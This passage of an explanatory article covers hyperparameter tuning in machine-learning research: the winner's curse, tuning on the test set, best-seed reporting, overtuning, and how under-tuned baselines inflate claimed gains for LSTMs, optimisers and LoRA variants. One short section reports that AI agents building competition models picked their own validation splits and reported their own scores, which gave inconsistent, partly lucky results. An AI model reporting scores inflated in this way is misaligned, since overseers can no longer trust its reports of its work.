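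Their results also give a sense of how much extra training is needed when settings are merely good. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model twice, once with the same settings throughout the network and once with separate settings for 13 types of component. The model with shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. After transfer to a run with about 600 times the compute, it needed 1.32 times as much. The researchers say they can't tell whether the penalty shrank, as the tolerant view predicts, or the separate settings transferred imperfectly. Even at 1.32 times, better settings would save about 24% of the compute. On a run costing $490 million, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, that would be nearly $120 million, if the saving lasted to that size.

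Nobody in these studies ran a search on a model much larger than a billion parameters, and the transfer to 6.7 billion was tested in only one run. The evidence supports the claim that larger models tolerate a wider range of settings, mainly for the learning rate, batch size and warm-up, but only between about 4 million and one billion parameters. Extending this finding to models with hundreds of billions of parameters is an extrapolation, and the field has already got one like it wrong.

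### Where trials are cheap

The models that need the most trials are also the cheapest to train. Lourie and colleagues report that their 4-million-parameter models train in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 configurations take less than 256 GPU-hours, or under $800 at about $3 an hour.

When training data grows in proportion to model size, doubling the size quadruples the compute. A single run at one billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 at 4 million. Training 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, which was enough to give an accurate law, took only about a third as much compute as one billion-parameter run. The whole comparison of pre-norm and post-norm took as much as four or five of the billion-parameter runs.

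The researchers also derive how to divide a fixed amount of compute among model sizes to predict a larger model's loss. In their example, the smallest model gets the most trials, and the largest gets few trials but most of the compute. They have not yet tried this in practice.

A team with enough compute for only one run at its target size has a good reason not to search for hyperparameters there. That reason doesn't excuse skipping the search on the small models from which the team took its settings, and it doesn't apply to a paper whose largest model has a few million parameters.

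## When a reported score is too high

A short hyperparameter search leaves the chosen configuration's true score below the best attainable score. But reporting the highest of many noisy scores overestimates that true score. If the overestimate is larger than the gap between the true score and the best attainable one, the reported score is above the best attainable score and is not a lower bound on it.

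### The luckiest of twenty

Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations that are all equally good, each with an expected accuracy of 80%, and scores each one on 1,600 validation examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600) = 0.01, or one point, so most of the scores fall between 78 and 82 although nothing real separates the configurations. She keeps the highest. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average error of a winner chosen this way as

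excess = standard error × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Configurations tried | m(N) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Her winning configuration will score about 81.9 on average. No configuration in the family has an expected score above 80, so a claim that the method reaches "at least 81.9" is wrong by 1.9 points. This upward error is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of configurations and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 6,400 examples would halve it.

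The bias is smaller when the configurations differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's true accuracy is on average 1.3 points above that of a typical configuration, and its score is a further 1.3 points too high. If they vary by three points, the excess falls to about 0.6 points, because the top score then usually goes to a configuration with high true accuracy.

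Scoring every configuration on the same examples also reduces the bias. If the 1,600 examples are hard, all 20 scores fall together, and this shared error doesn't affect which is highest. On 58 classification datasets, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured an inflation of 0.27 points of accuracy after 80 candidates, while a formula that treats the errors as independent gave an upper bound of 1.30 points. Part of the difference arises because they compared the highest test score with that of a well-chosen candidate, not an average one. Still, 1.9 standard errors is best treated as the worst case for 20 trials.

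### Reporting the winner's validation score

The simplest way to publish an inflated score is to report the validation score used to choose the winning model. Scoring that model once on fresh data removes the bias. When data are too scarce for that, a researcher can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search on several splits of the data and scores each winner on data its search never used. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that the result estimates the performance of the tuning procedure, not of the one released model.

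A researcher can also estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) did this for programs that repeatedly rewrite a language model's prompt and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a fixed set of questions. With 100 questions and nine candidates, none of them a real improvement, the best candidate would show a median gain of 2.6 points, and its gain would exceed 4.6 points 5% of the time. The actual run gained 1.3 points, which is weak evidence of any improvement. On a set of mathematics problems, the best of three candidates gained 6.0 points, while luck alone would produce a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time. That prompt also gained 4.4 points on a held-out test set.

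### Tuning on the test set

Many researchers tune and report on the same data because benchmark organisers withhold the official test labels. This is usual for ImageNet, a large image collection, and GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measures the effect of this practice using five benchmarks: MNIST-1D (a small artificial set of digit-like signals), CIFAR-10, and the GLUE tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA.

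The researchers tested eight models on each benchmark. They ran each model 30 times, each time with a new random split of the data and 30 random configurations, for a total of 36,000 trained models across the benchmarks. In every run they picked the best of the 30 trained models by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set.

| Benchmark | Average inflation, in points (range over eight models) | Models that changed rank when only they used the test set | Models that changed rank when all used it |
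|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 | 1 |

Eighteen of the 40 models changed rank when one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not. When every model was tuned on the test set, only two changed rank, each by passing a neighbour within 0.3 points, and the best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Within each benchmark, tuning on the test set inflated most models' scores by similar amounts, so most ranks stayed the same.

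At least some of the extra accuracy from tuning on the test set was luck. On 2,000 newly collected images similar to those in CIFAR-10, the configurations chosen on the original test data averaged 86.12% accuracy, compared with 86.16% for those chosen on validation data. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, tuning on the test set gained nothing, almost always because tuning on validation data had picked the same configuration.

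The researchers conclude that scores tuned on the test set are still useful for comparing with each other, provided that authors disclose the practice. They don't recommend it, and they call a comparison between test-tuned and validation-tuned models unfair. They also stress that the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 cases. Inflation that small can still matter when scores are averaged, because averaging over 30 runs cuts random variation more than fivefold but doesn't reduce the inflation, which is always upward.

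The reassuring result about rankings depends on the set-up. Every model got 30 trials, and the inflation would probably cancel less well if one team ran 300. When the researchers reran one small network with 100 trials and more data, the inflation stayed small. But they used only random search, which doesn't learn from earlier test scores, and they note that Bayesian or manual tuning could exploit the test set more. Their largest model had 142 million parameters, and they tested no regression tasks. Most of their models' scores were also at least half a point apart, whereas many papers compare variants of one model that differ by a few tenths of a point.

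A much larger survey, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), reports a bigger effect, but part of it comes from finding better models. Roth ran experiments on 2,047 tabular datasets, with a median of about 1,900 rows, and measured AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that ranks every positive case above every negative one. Picking the best of ten configurations on the test set raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.040 over a configuration picked at random. The gain was still 0.039 with 10,000 rows, where luck matters much less, and Roth attributes what remains at large sizes to genuine differences between models. The 0.040 therefore overstates how much a researcher would gain by tuning on the test set instead of on a validation set.

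### Reporting the best seed

Reporting the best of several random seeds can also inflate a score. In the earlier example, the best of ten runs of one configuration came out about 0.8 points too high. In Roth's survey, reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.045 on average. The gain depends heavily on the set-up. In a separate experiment in the survey, it was 0.016 for random forests with ten seeds and 0.026 with 100, and there was none for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed. The gain also fell to 0.007 on datasets with 5,000 rows, so this is mainly a problem for small datasets.

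Some seeds produce better models, and a reader who downloads the trained weights gets that benefit, but one who retrains the model with a new seed should expect average performance. Good seeds can also be hard to identify without the test set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini language model. The developers trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and chose the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 compared with the median seed. Choosing a better type of probe mattered much more, with a loss of 0.025 for the best type and 0.064 for a simple one. The best seed on the test set was often much better than the chosen one. Reporting its score would have overstated the gain from seed selection, because the developers could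 not have identified that seed without using the test set.

Best-seed reporting can also change which model appears best. *The FID Lottery* (2026) scored 25 training runs of an image generator on ten sets of images each, drawn with different sampling seeds. The run with the best single score was not the run with the best average. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) calls deliberate best-seed reporting "seed hacking" and simulates it with repeated runs of one training method, so every improvement the simulated researcher finds is false.

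### Overtuning

A noisy validation score can make the reported score too high, and it can also lead the search to a worse configuration. At each step of a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) define overtuning as the test error of the current incumbent minus the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point.

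Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20%, and the search then adopts incumbents with test errors of 16% and then 17%, while the validation error falls each time. The overtuning is one point, the rise from 16% to 17%. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement in test error during the search, here four points, which gives 0.25. If the last incumbent had a test error of 21%, relative overtuning would be 5/4 = 1.25, and not tuning at all would have been better. Schneider and colleagues call anything above 1 severe.

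A validation score can be too optimistic without any overtuning, because the search may still have picked the right configuration. If there is overtuning, a score on fresh data is still unbiased and, apart from ordinary measurement error, a valid lower bound, but it is lower than it would have been if the search had stopped sooner.

Schneider and colleagues looked for overtuning in seven public collections of tuning records, with validation and test results for linear models, tree-based models and neural networks. About 60% of the searches showed none, 70% lost less than a tenth of their best improvement, and about 10% showed severe overtuning. One collection had almost none, while in two others more than half of the searches showed some and over 15% showed severe overtuning.

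These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no incumbent beat the first configuration's test result by at least 0.001, because relative overtuning is unstable or undefined there. Severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all searches. But tuning also did harm in any excluded search that moved to a worse configuration, so the share of searches in which it made things worse could well be higher than 6%.

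To find out what affects overtuning, they analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, covering four kinds of model, three performance measures and training sets of 500 to 5,000 rows. Longer searches were more likely to show overtuning, though the effect levelled off. Flexible models were much more prone to it than a simple linear one. Having 5,000 rows instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by almost half, and replacing a single validation split with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut them by nearly 40%. Five-fold cross-validation trains on four-fifths of the data and scores on the rest, repeating this five times so that every row is used once for validation.

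Other remedies had mixed results. Overtuning was slightly more likely with Bayesian search than with random search, but much milder. A rule for stopping the search early helped only a little. Drawing a new split for each trial helped when the search used a single split and AUC, but made overtuning slightly worse overall. Setting aside extra data just for the final choice can backfire because it leaves less data for the search, according to earlier work that Schneider and colleagues cite.

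Nearly all of this evidence comes from small datasets, but noisy selection also affects newer systems. In the prompt-rewriting study, one accepted edit gained 0.8 points on the selection questions and lost 6.2 on the test set. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents at Meta that build models for 30 past data-science competitions. When the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, their test results peaked early and then fell slightly. They beat 56.8% of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72.

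The researchers then fixed one set of hidden examples for scoring every candidate and another for choosing the final one. With this change, the agents' score rose from 71.8% to 76.0% over the same period. Choosing the final model on the examples used in the search worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to inconsistent scoring, including lucky splits and bugs, rather than to the agents memorising the validation data. They add that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more compute.

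### A time limit that nobody enforced

The best attainable score assumes a fixed amount of compute, so a program can exceed that score by running past its stated time limit. Zhang and Zhao found that their own software, Orcetra, had this problem and had also been tuned on the test set. Orcetra does automated machine learning, which means it chooses a model and its settings for a table of data without human help. On 513 datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each, it had the best score on 57.1%, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established programs.

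Orcetra scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score, while its rivals chose candidates using training data and used the test set only once. It also checked the clock only before starting a candidate, so a slow one ran to the end however long it took. Its median run took 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. A statistical test found its lead over FLAML highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁵), but the test measures only whether the lead is consistent across datasets, and these flaws favoured Orcetra on most of them.

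Zhang and Zhao reran 143 of the datasets with selection on a validation set, a deadline enforced by a separate process, and an equal share of the processor for each program. Orcetra's win rate on them fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, compared with 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon. Zhang and Zhao could no longer distinguish Orcetra's lead over either program from chance.

To separate the causes, they scored the same searches on 104 datasets with two selection methods. Orcetra won 37.5% of the datasets when it chose on the test set and 32.7% when it chose on the validation set, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the rest of the drop to unequal compute, but they inferred this from the remainder and did not measure it. This explanation fits an earlier 30-second comparison with FLAML less well, because Orcetra won 78.4% of the datasets there even though median times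 were nearly equal. Orcetra did run long on some of those datasets, but choosing on the test set may have raised its win rate by more than 4.8 points in that comparison.

A small bias was enough to affect the win rate because the margins were small too. Choosing on the test set added only 0.27 points of accuracy on average, and nothing on two-thirds of the classification datasets. But in the original comparison, Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on classification datasets was 0.10 points.

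### Which way the error points

Both errors can affect the same score. In the earlier example of a ten-trial random search, the winner was typically 0.3, 1.3 or 2.0 points below the best attainable score, depending on whether two, four or six hyperparameters mattered. Suppose that reporting the winner's validation score adds one point. The published score is then about 0.7 points too high when two hyperparameters matter, 0.3 too low when four matter and 1.0 too low when six matter.

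More trials reduce the shortfall but increase the selection bias, which can reach 1.5 standard errors with ten trials and 2.5 with 100. A claimed lower bound is therefore most likely to be false after a long search on a small validation set.

A reader can't tell whether a reported score of 80 after 50 trials is too high or too low without knowing how the researchers chose the configuration and scored it.

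## How unequal tuning changes which method appears to win

Researchers who propose a new method usually spend weeks tuning it. The easiest way to get a baseline, the existing method they compare it with, is to copy its score from an earlier paper or run it with the settings its developers published. The new method has then been tuned far more than the baseline, so its score is probably closer to the best it could attain, and part of the measured gain comes from the extra tuning.

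Suppose two methods could both reach a score of 80. A team runs 100 tuning trials of its own method and gets 79.8, then runs the baseline with settings from an old paper and gets 77. The team reports a gain of 2.8 points, but the true gain is zero. The baseline is under-tuned, meaning that a modest further search would clearly improve it. A reader can't detect this from the scores, because each one is only a lower bound on what its method can reach.

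Unequal tuning can happen without any intent to mislead. Developing a method involves trying many versions of it on the benchmark, which is tuning even if no one calls it a search.

### The LSTM and its successors

An early and thorough demonstration came from language models that preceded transformers. The standard design, the LSTM, dated from 1997. By 2017 two newer designs had better published results: the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, an architecture produced by automated search. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three with the same Bayesian search software, Google's Vizier. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, the balance between parts of the model, and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit memorisation. They held the total number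 of parameters fixed and ran each search until it seemed to have converged, which took about 1,500 trials in one case.

The table gives results on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
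| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 (24 million) |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 (24 million) |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 (24 million) |

Tuning improved all three models, but the LSTM gained more than twice as much as either of the others and moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its developers had already tuned it extensively, but they can't rule out that their own set-up somehow favours LSTMs.

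Earlier researchers had produced their results on Wikitext-2, their second dataset, with settings tuned on the Penn Treebank. With those copied settings, a 24-million-parameter LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3. With its own search, it reached 65.9. The tuned RHN got 75.6 and the tuned NAS model 69.8, so the LSTM would have ranked last of the three with copied settings and first with its own.

Differences between random seeds don't explain these results. After retraining the best configurations with new seeds, Melis and colleagues concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 is reliable on these datasets. But the evidence that the newer designs had no real advantage is stronger than the evidence that the LSTM is better. On a third, larger dataset, the LSTM and the RHN tied, and Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long on it as the RHN's developers had.

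### Optimisers that claimed to halve training time

The same thing has happened with optimisers for much larger language models. AdamW is the usual choice, and papers proposing replacements typically claim that the new optimiser trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The October 2026 version of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compares AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning each separately in three phases.

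In the first phase, the researchers changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated until no change did. They did this for every optimiser in six settings: models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest model trained on two, four and eight times as much data. In the second phase, they added six settings and retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For Muon that was only the learning rate, while for AdamW it was the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size. In the third phase, they fitted formulas to the 12 sets of results and used the formulas to choose hyperparameters for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

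Speedup here is the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needed. No optimiser exceeded a speedup of 1.4 against the tuned AdamW. The fastest were those that transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, such as Muon and SOAP, which averaged about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters. Optimisers that, like AdamW, treat each weight separately averaged under 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best speedup was about 1.1. After the longest training runs at that size, Muon's average score on ten downstream tasks was 66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

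Better tuning of AdamW explains most of the drop from 2 to 1.4. Many of the earlier comparisons used the training settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. For a model with 100 million parameters, the researchers found that changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimiser with no advantage over well-tuned AdamW could therefore have seemed to halve training time.

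The further drop from 1.4 to 1.1 came as the models grew, and a perfectly tuned comparison at small scale would not have predicted it. The 1.1 is also less certain than the small-model figures. At 1.2 billion parameters, the researchers checked their formula against a full search, which improved the loss by no more than 0.003, but they did this only for AdamW. If the formula predicts Muon's settings less well, 1.1 understates Muon's lead.

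Comparing two methods at the same settings can still favour the method those settings were tuned for. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimiser. Kron, a matrix-based optimiser, beat AdamW only with a weight decay of about 0.5. A researcher who kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 would have concluded that Kron was no better than AdamW.

A baseline can be weak even after tuning. Sophia, an optimiser with a claimed twofold speedup, was originally compared with AdamW at a tuned learning rate. But the code used for that comparison did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at a much lower learning rate than it does on properly shuffled text. In a later comparison, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

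### One learning rate for every method

A more recent example comes from fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, which uses far fewer computing resources than updating everything. Many papers have proposed improved versions. The reported gain on commonsense reasoning was 37.2% for one version, DoRA, and a further 40.0% over DoRA for another, LoFT.

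Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 of these papers and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. They then tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants on four kinds of task, using models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. After tuning, the best scores of all ten methods were within 1% to 2% of each other. In one experiment, which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the best and worst methods differed by 0.84 points.

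The best learning rates in that experiment were much further apart, differing by a factor of ten between ordinary LoRA and PiSSA, a variant that starts the added matrices from the main components of the original weights. Some variants start training at a point where the loss curves more sharply, so they need smaller steps. Testing every method at the same rate therefore partly measures which method that rate suits.

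The Well, a public collection of physics simulation data, includes published baseline scores for two convolutional networks and two neural operators. Neural operators are networks that learn to predict how a simulated system, such as a mixing fluid, will develop. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), researchers lightly tuned one operator for each dataset within the same 12-hour limit. It beat both published operator scores on 15 of 17 tasks, sometimes cutting the error by a factor of ten to a hundred. On one task, its error was at least 75 times lower than that of any of the four baselines. The researchers didn't conclude that neural operators are the better architecture, because nobody had tuned the convolutional networks in the same way.

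Researchers can also reach unreliable conclusions when they have no method of their own to promote. Computational linguists train small language models to study which grammatical patterns a model can learn and how people process language, often with arbitrarily chosen hyperparameters. In *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated three such studies, from 2020, 2022 and 2024, while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the conclusions about the models' linguistic abilities and could reverse the models' ranking. They warn that some earlier findings may reflect how well a model happened to train rather than what its architecture tends to learn.

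### Settings and seeds in 160,000 training runs

Omi and colleagues' study of robot control and Atari games, whose tuning curves were described earlier, is large enough to show how often settings matter more than chance. They trained 162,864 policies (models that choose actions) using ten algorithms and 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. For comparison, they ran the original code of several algorithms with the settings its developers recommended or those published for the most similar dataset.

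On the 49 datasets with results for both published and tuned settings, BCQ beat IQL, a newer algorithm, with the published settings. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both summary measures, so the published settings had put the newer method at a disadvantage. Simple imitation of the recorded actions had often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it ranked near the middle on the robot tasks, and a version trained only on the better recordings came first on Atari.

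A standard software library's default settings performed poorly too. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the recorded policies, six algorithms averaged 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 after full tuning, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. A researcher who runs a baseline with these defaults could easily beat it without having improved anything.

Omi and colleagues then compared how much scores varied between configurations with how much they varied between seeds for the same configuration. Configurations caused more variation in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after the researchers removed outlying configurations. A team that runs a copied baseline configuration with five seeds and reports a narrow error bar has therefore usually measured the smaller source of uncertainty. Running more seeds would narrow the error bar but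 would not bring the baseline closer to its best score.

Among the best quarter of configurations, the two sources were about equal. This is partly because choosing the highest scores always reduces their spread, and the 92% also depends on how wide the search ranges were. Still, the result suggests that tuning matters most while a baseline may be far from its best, and that repeated seeds matter more once both methods are well tuned and close together.

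Tuning every method equally can still produce the wrong ranking if each gets only a little tuning. On the robot tasks described earlier, good scores appeared within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

### Separating architecture from tuning

AI agents can now improve a training program by editing its code, running it, and keeping the edits that help. An agent may change the architecture and the learning rate in the same session, so readers can't tell from the final gain which kind of change produced it. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, separated the two effects by running a second agent told to change only hyperparameters.

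Both agents used GPT-5.4 and started from the same 8.6-million-parameter transformer. Each search consisted of about 100 five-minute experiments, and Wijaya repeated it three to five times per condition. The losses below are in bits per byte, and lower is better. SMILES is a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters.

| Data | Default program | Tuning only | Architecture and tuning |
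|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 1.153 | 1.147 | 1.123 |
| Molecules (SMILES) | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.586 |

On English, tuning accounts for 19% of the total gain and architecture for the other 81%. On molecules, the tuning-only agent did better than the unrestricted agent. If Wijaya had run only the unrestricted agent, that agent's new molecular architectures would have appeared to beat the default, even though the tuned default beats them. On a third dataset, of protein sequences, the total gain was about 0.01, and neither the tuning gain nor the architecture gain was statistically significant.

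Wijaya somewhat overstates the case in calling architecture search on molecules counterproductive. The tuning-only agent found good settings significantly sooner, but the two final losses did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). The 81% in the English split includes some tuning, because the unrestricted agent could adjust the learning rate to suit each new architecture.

Selection bias affects the shares as well. Each agent's loss is the best of about 100 noisy runs, while the default's comes from one run, so some of the gain over the default is luck. Both agents had roughly the same number of runs, so this bias affects the comparison between them less. The architecture gain on English is therefore the better-supported part of the result. It applies to very small models and very short runs. When Wijaya trained 20 molecular architectures for both five minutes and two hours, the two rankings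 agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.54).

### Claims that survived equal tuning

Some new methods keep their lead when the baseline gets the same tuning. The AlgoPerf competition, described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), is a carefully controlled example. It measured how quickly training algorithms reached a target score on tasks including image classification, speech recognition and translation. In one track, each team supplied a single search space for all the tasks. For each task, the organisers drew five configurations from that space and recorded how long the fastest took to reach the target. They repeated this five times with new seeds and used the median time. They also tuned a baseline, NadamW (a variant of AdamW), specifically for these rules and gave it the same five trials.

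Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser, won this track and trained about 28% faster than the NadamW baseline on average over eight tasks. Researchers had claimed for years that matrix-based optimisers beat the usual kind, but the extra calculations make each update slower. The competition measured elapsed time, so the 28% already accounts for the slower updates. Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks but reached the target on nearly all of them, so its win didn't depend on one favourable task. It was only about 2% faster than the second-placed entry, so the evidence that it beats NadamW is much stronger than the evidence that it is the best of the new optimisers.

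The second track had no separate tuning trials. An entry could adjust its own settings while it trained, but that time counted as training time. Schedule-Free AdamW, an algorithm that removes the need to plan the decay of the learning rate in advance, won this track and was about 8% faster than the baseline. It was the only entry to beat the baseline, compared with five in the first track. Scoring both tracks took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight processors each, far more computing time than most teams have for a comparison.

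The Schedule-Free result also held up when the organisers repeated the exercise on newer hardware with an added language-modelling task. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* reports results for 13 entries, each using one configuration for all nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. Two of its developers co-wrote the report, and the organisers had changed the submission rules to allow a fix for one of its faults. But the older version, without the fix, came third.

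The runner-up was listed as AdEMAMix, which supplements AdamW's short-term average of recent gradients with a much longer one. In that entry, the longer average would have taken full effect only after 500,000 updates, but no task ran for more than about 113,000, so the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the longer average finished twelfth. Anyone reading only the leaderboard names would have credited AdEMAMix with a result that came from tuning the AdamW baseline.

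This leaderboard controls the tuning that happens during scoring, but not the tuning teams do before they submit. Two entries used Muon and scored 0.28 and 0.42 on the benchmark. When the organisers ran the stronger program with the weaker entry's settings and then switched back, the settings alone accounted for 0.11 of the 0.14 difference. The ranking therefore still reflects how well each team chose its one configuration.

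SOAP and Muon, two optimisers from the language-model comparison, also kept a lead. SOAP's developers had tuned AdamW separately before claiming a speedup of 1.4, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* notes that their claim was the closest to the measured gain. Muon's speedup on small models was about 1.3, well short of the 2 that some researchers had claimed, but still a gain. Muon also beat AdamW in all 20 of the paired runs by Akhtar and colleagues described earlier, after an equal hyperparameter search for each. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* cites two further benchmarks in which Muon did well, one of models that simulate dynamical systems and one covering 17 tabular datasets.

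### Why some leads last

The claims that held up differ most clearly from those that shrank in how the original comparison treated the baseline. SOAP's developers ran a separate search for AdamW, and Shampoo had to beat a baseline that the organisers had tuned. Most of the LoRA papers used one learning rate throughout, and many of the optimiser papers reused GPT-3's settings. A separate search doesn't guarantee that a claim will hold up, as Sophia's developers found, but claims made without one have usually shrunk.

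The kind of change a new method makes probably matters too. If it mainly alters the effective size of the training steps, a better learning rate can give the baseline the same benefit. Several of the LoRA variants change only the starting point of training, and their advantage disappeared once each method had a suitable learning rate. The matrix-based optimisers treat a weight matrix as a whole, which no setting of AdamW can do, and on small models they kept a larger lead than the variants closest to AdamW. Wijaya suggests that the default architecture was already close to the best on molecules, which left little for a new one to add.

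Researchers are more likely to use thousands of runs to re-test a result they doubt, so the share of claims that fail in these published re-tests probably overstates the share that would fail in general. Benchmarks such as AlgoPerf are less exposed to this problem because developers choose to enter their own methods, although those with a weak method may not enter it.

Even with equal tuning, the winner can depend on whether researchers choose a configuration for each task or one for all tasks. In the AlgoPerf report, the organisers ran 100 configurations each of Muon and NadamW and scored them by speed, with higher scores better. When they chose the best configuration for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NadamW 1.51. When they chose one configuration for all nine tasks, NadamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93. Both comparisons are fair, so a team that can tune for its own task should prefer Muon,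 and one that wants a single default should slightly prefer NadamW.

Two careful benchmarks of language-model optimisers disagree for a similar reason. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two variants of AdamW, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon, while the three-phase study found that Muon beat Mars. According to the three-phase study, most of the disagreement comes from batch size. Semenov's most heavily tuned experiments used at most about 100,000 tokens per update, which suits a few processors, while the three-phase study used at least 400,000, which suits many. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradients, so they can help more with small batches, where the gradients are noisier.

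## Designing a fair comparison on a limited budget

The claims that lasted mostly came from comparisons in which the baseline had its own hyperparameter search. A researcher planning such a comparison has to decide how much tuning each model gets, and she can't always equalize both trials and compute. If one model takes twenty times as long to train as the other, the same number of trials takes twenty times the compute.

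### What to hold equal

Suppose a small model trains in one GPU-hour and a large one in 20, and each has a budget of 100 GPU-hours. With equal compute, the small model gets 100 random trials and the large one gets five. With equal trials, both get five and the small model uses only five GPU-hours. Giving both 100 trials would take 2,000 GPU-hours for the large model.

The earlier formula for the gap after a random search shows roughly what each rule favours. Assume that four hyperparameters matter for both models and that the scale is five points of accuracy. A search of five trials then typically stops 1.8 points below the best attainable score, and a search of 100 trials stops 0.4 points below it. If the large model is truly one point better, it will typically win by a point under equal trials and lose by 0.4 points under equal compute. The small model is therefore the better choice for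 someone with only 100 GPU-hours. The equal-trials result is still better evidence of which model has the higher best attainable score, because the two gaps roughly cancel.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers with 5 to 90 million parameters, describes equal compute and equal numbers of trials as equally valid rules for comparison. It uses equal compute, on the grounds that practitioners work under the same constraint. Each combination of model and training method got 140 minutes of tuning, with a scheduler that stopped weak trials early. The largest models probably completed far fewer trials than the smallest, so a small model's narrow lead over a large one may partly reflect the equal-compute rule.

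The same benchmark compares two training losses, one of which, TRADES, has an extra hyperparameter. The researchers fixed it at 1 because tuning it would have given TRADES more freedom than the other loss. TRADES still did better overall. Tuning the extra hyperparameter could only have raised its best attainable score, so leaving it untuned makes the result stronger. If TRADES had lost, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the fixed value might have been the cause.

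Researchers can also give both methods the same search space, but this is fair only if the space contains good values for both. For example, the best learning rates of the LoRA variants described earlier differed by a factor of ten.

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physics, recommends comparing architectures with only one resource held equal, such as arithmetic operations, GPU-hours, energy or training data. Each architecture then gets its own best model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size within that limit. The ranking may depend on the resource, because a deep network can take more GPU-hours than a shallow one for the same number of operations. The guide also notes that compute used for tuning is no longer available for the final training run.

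### Counting tuning as part of the method

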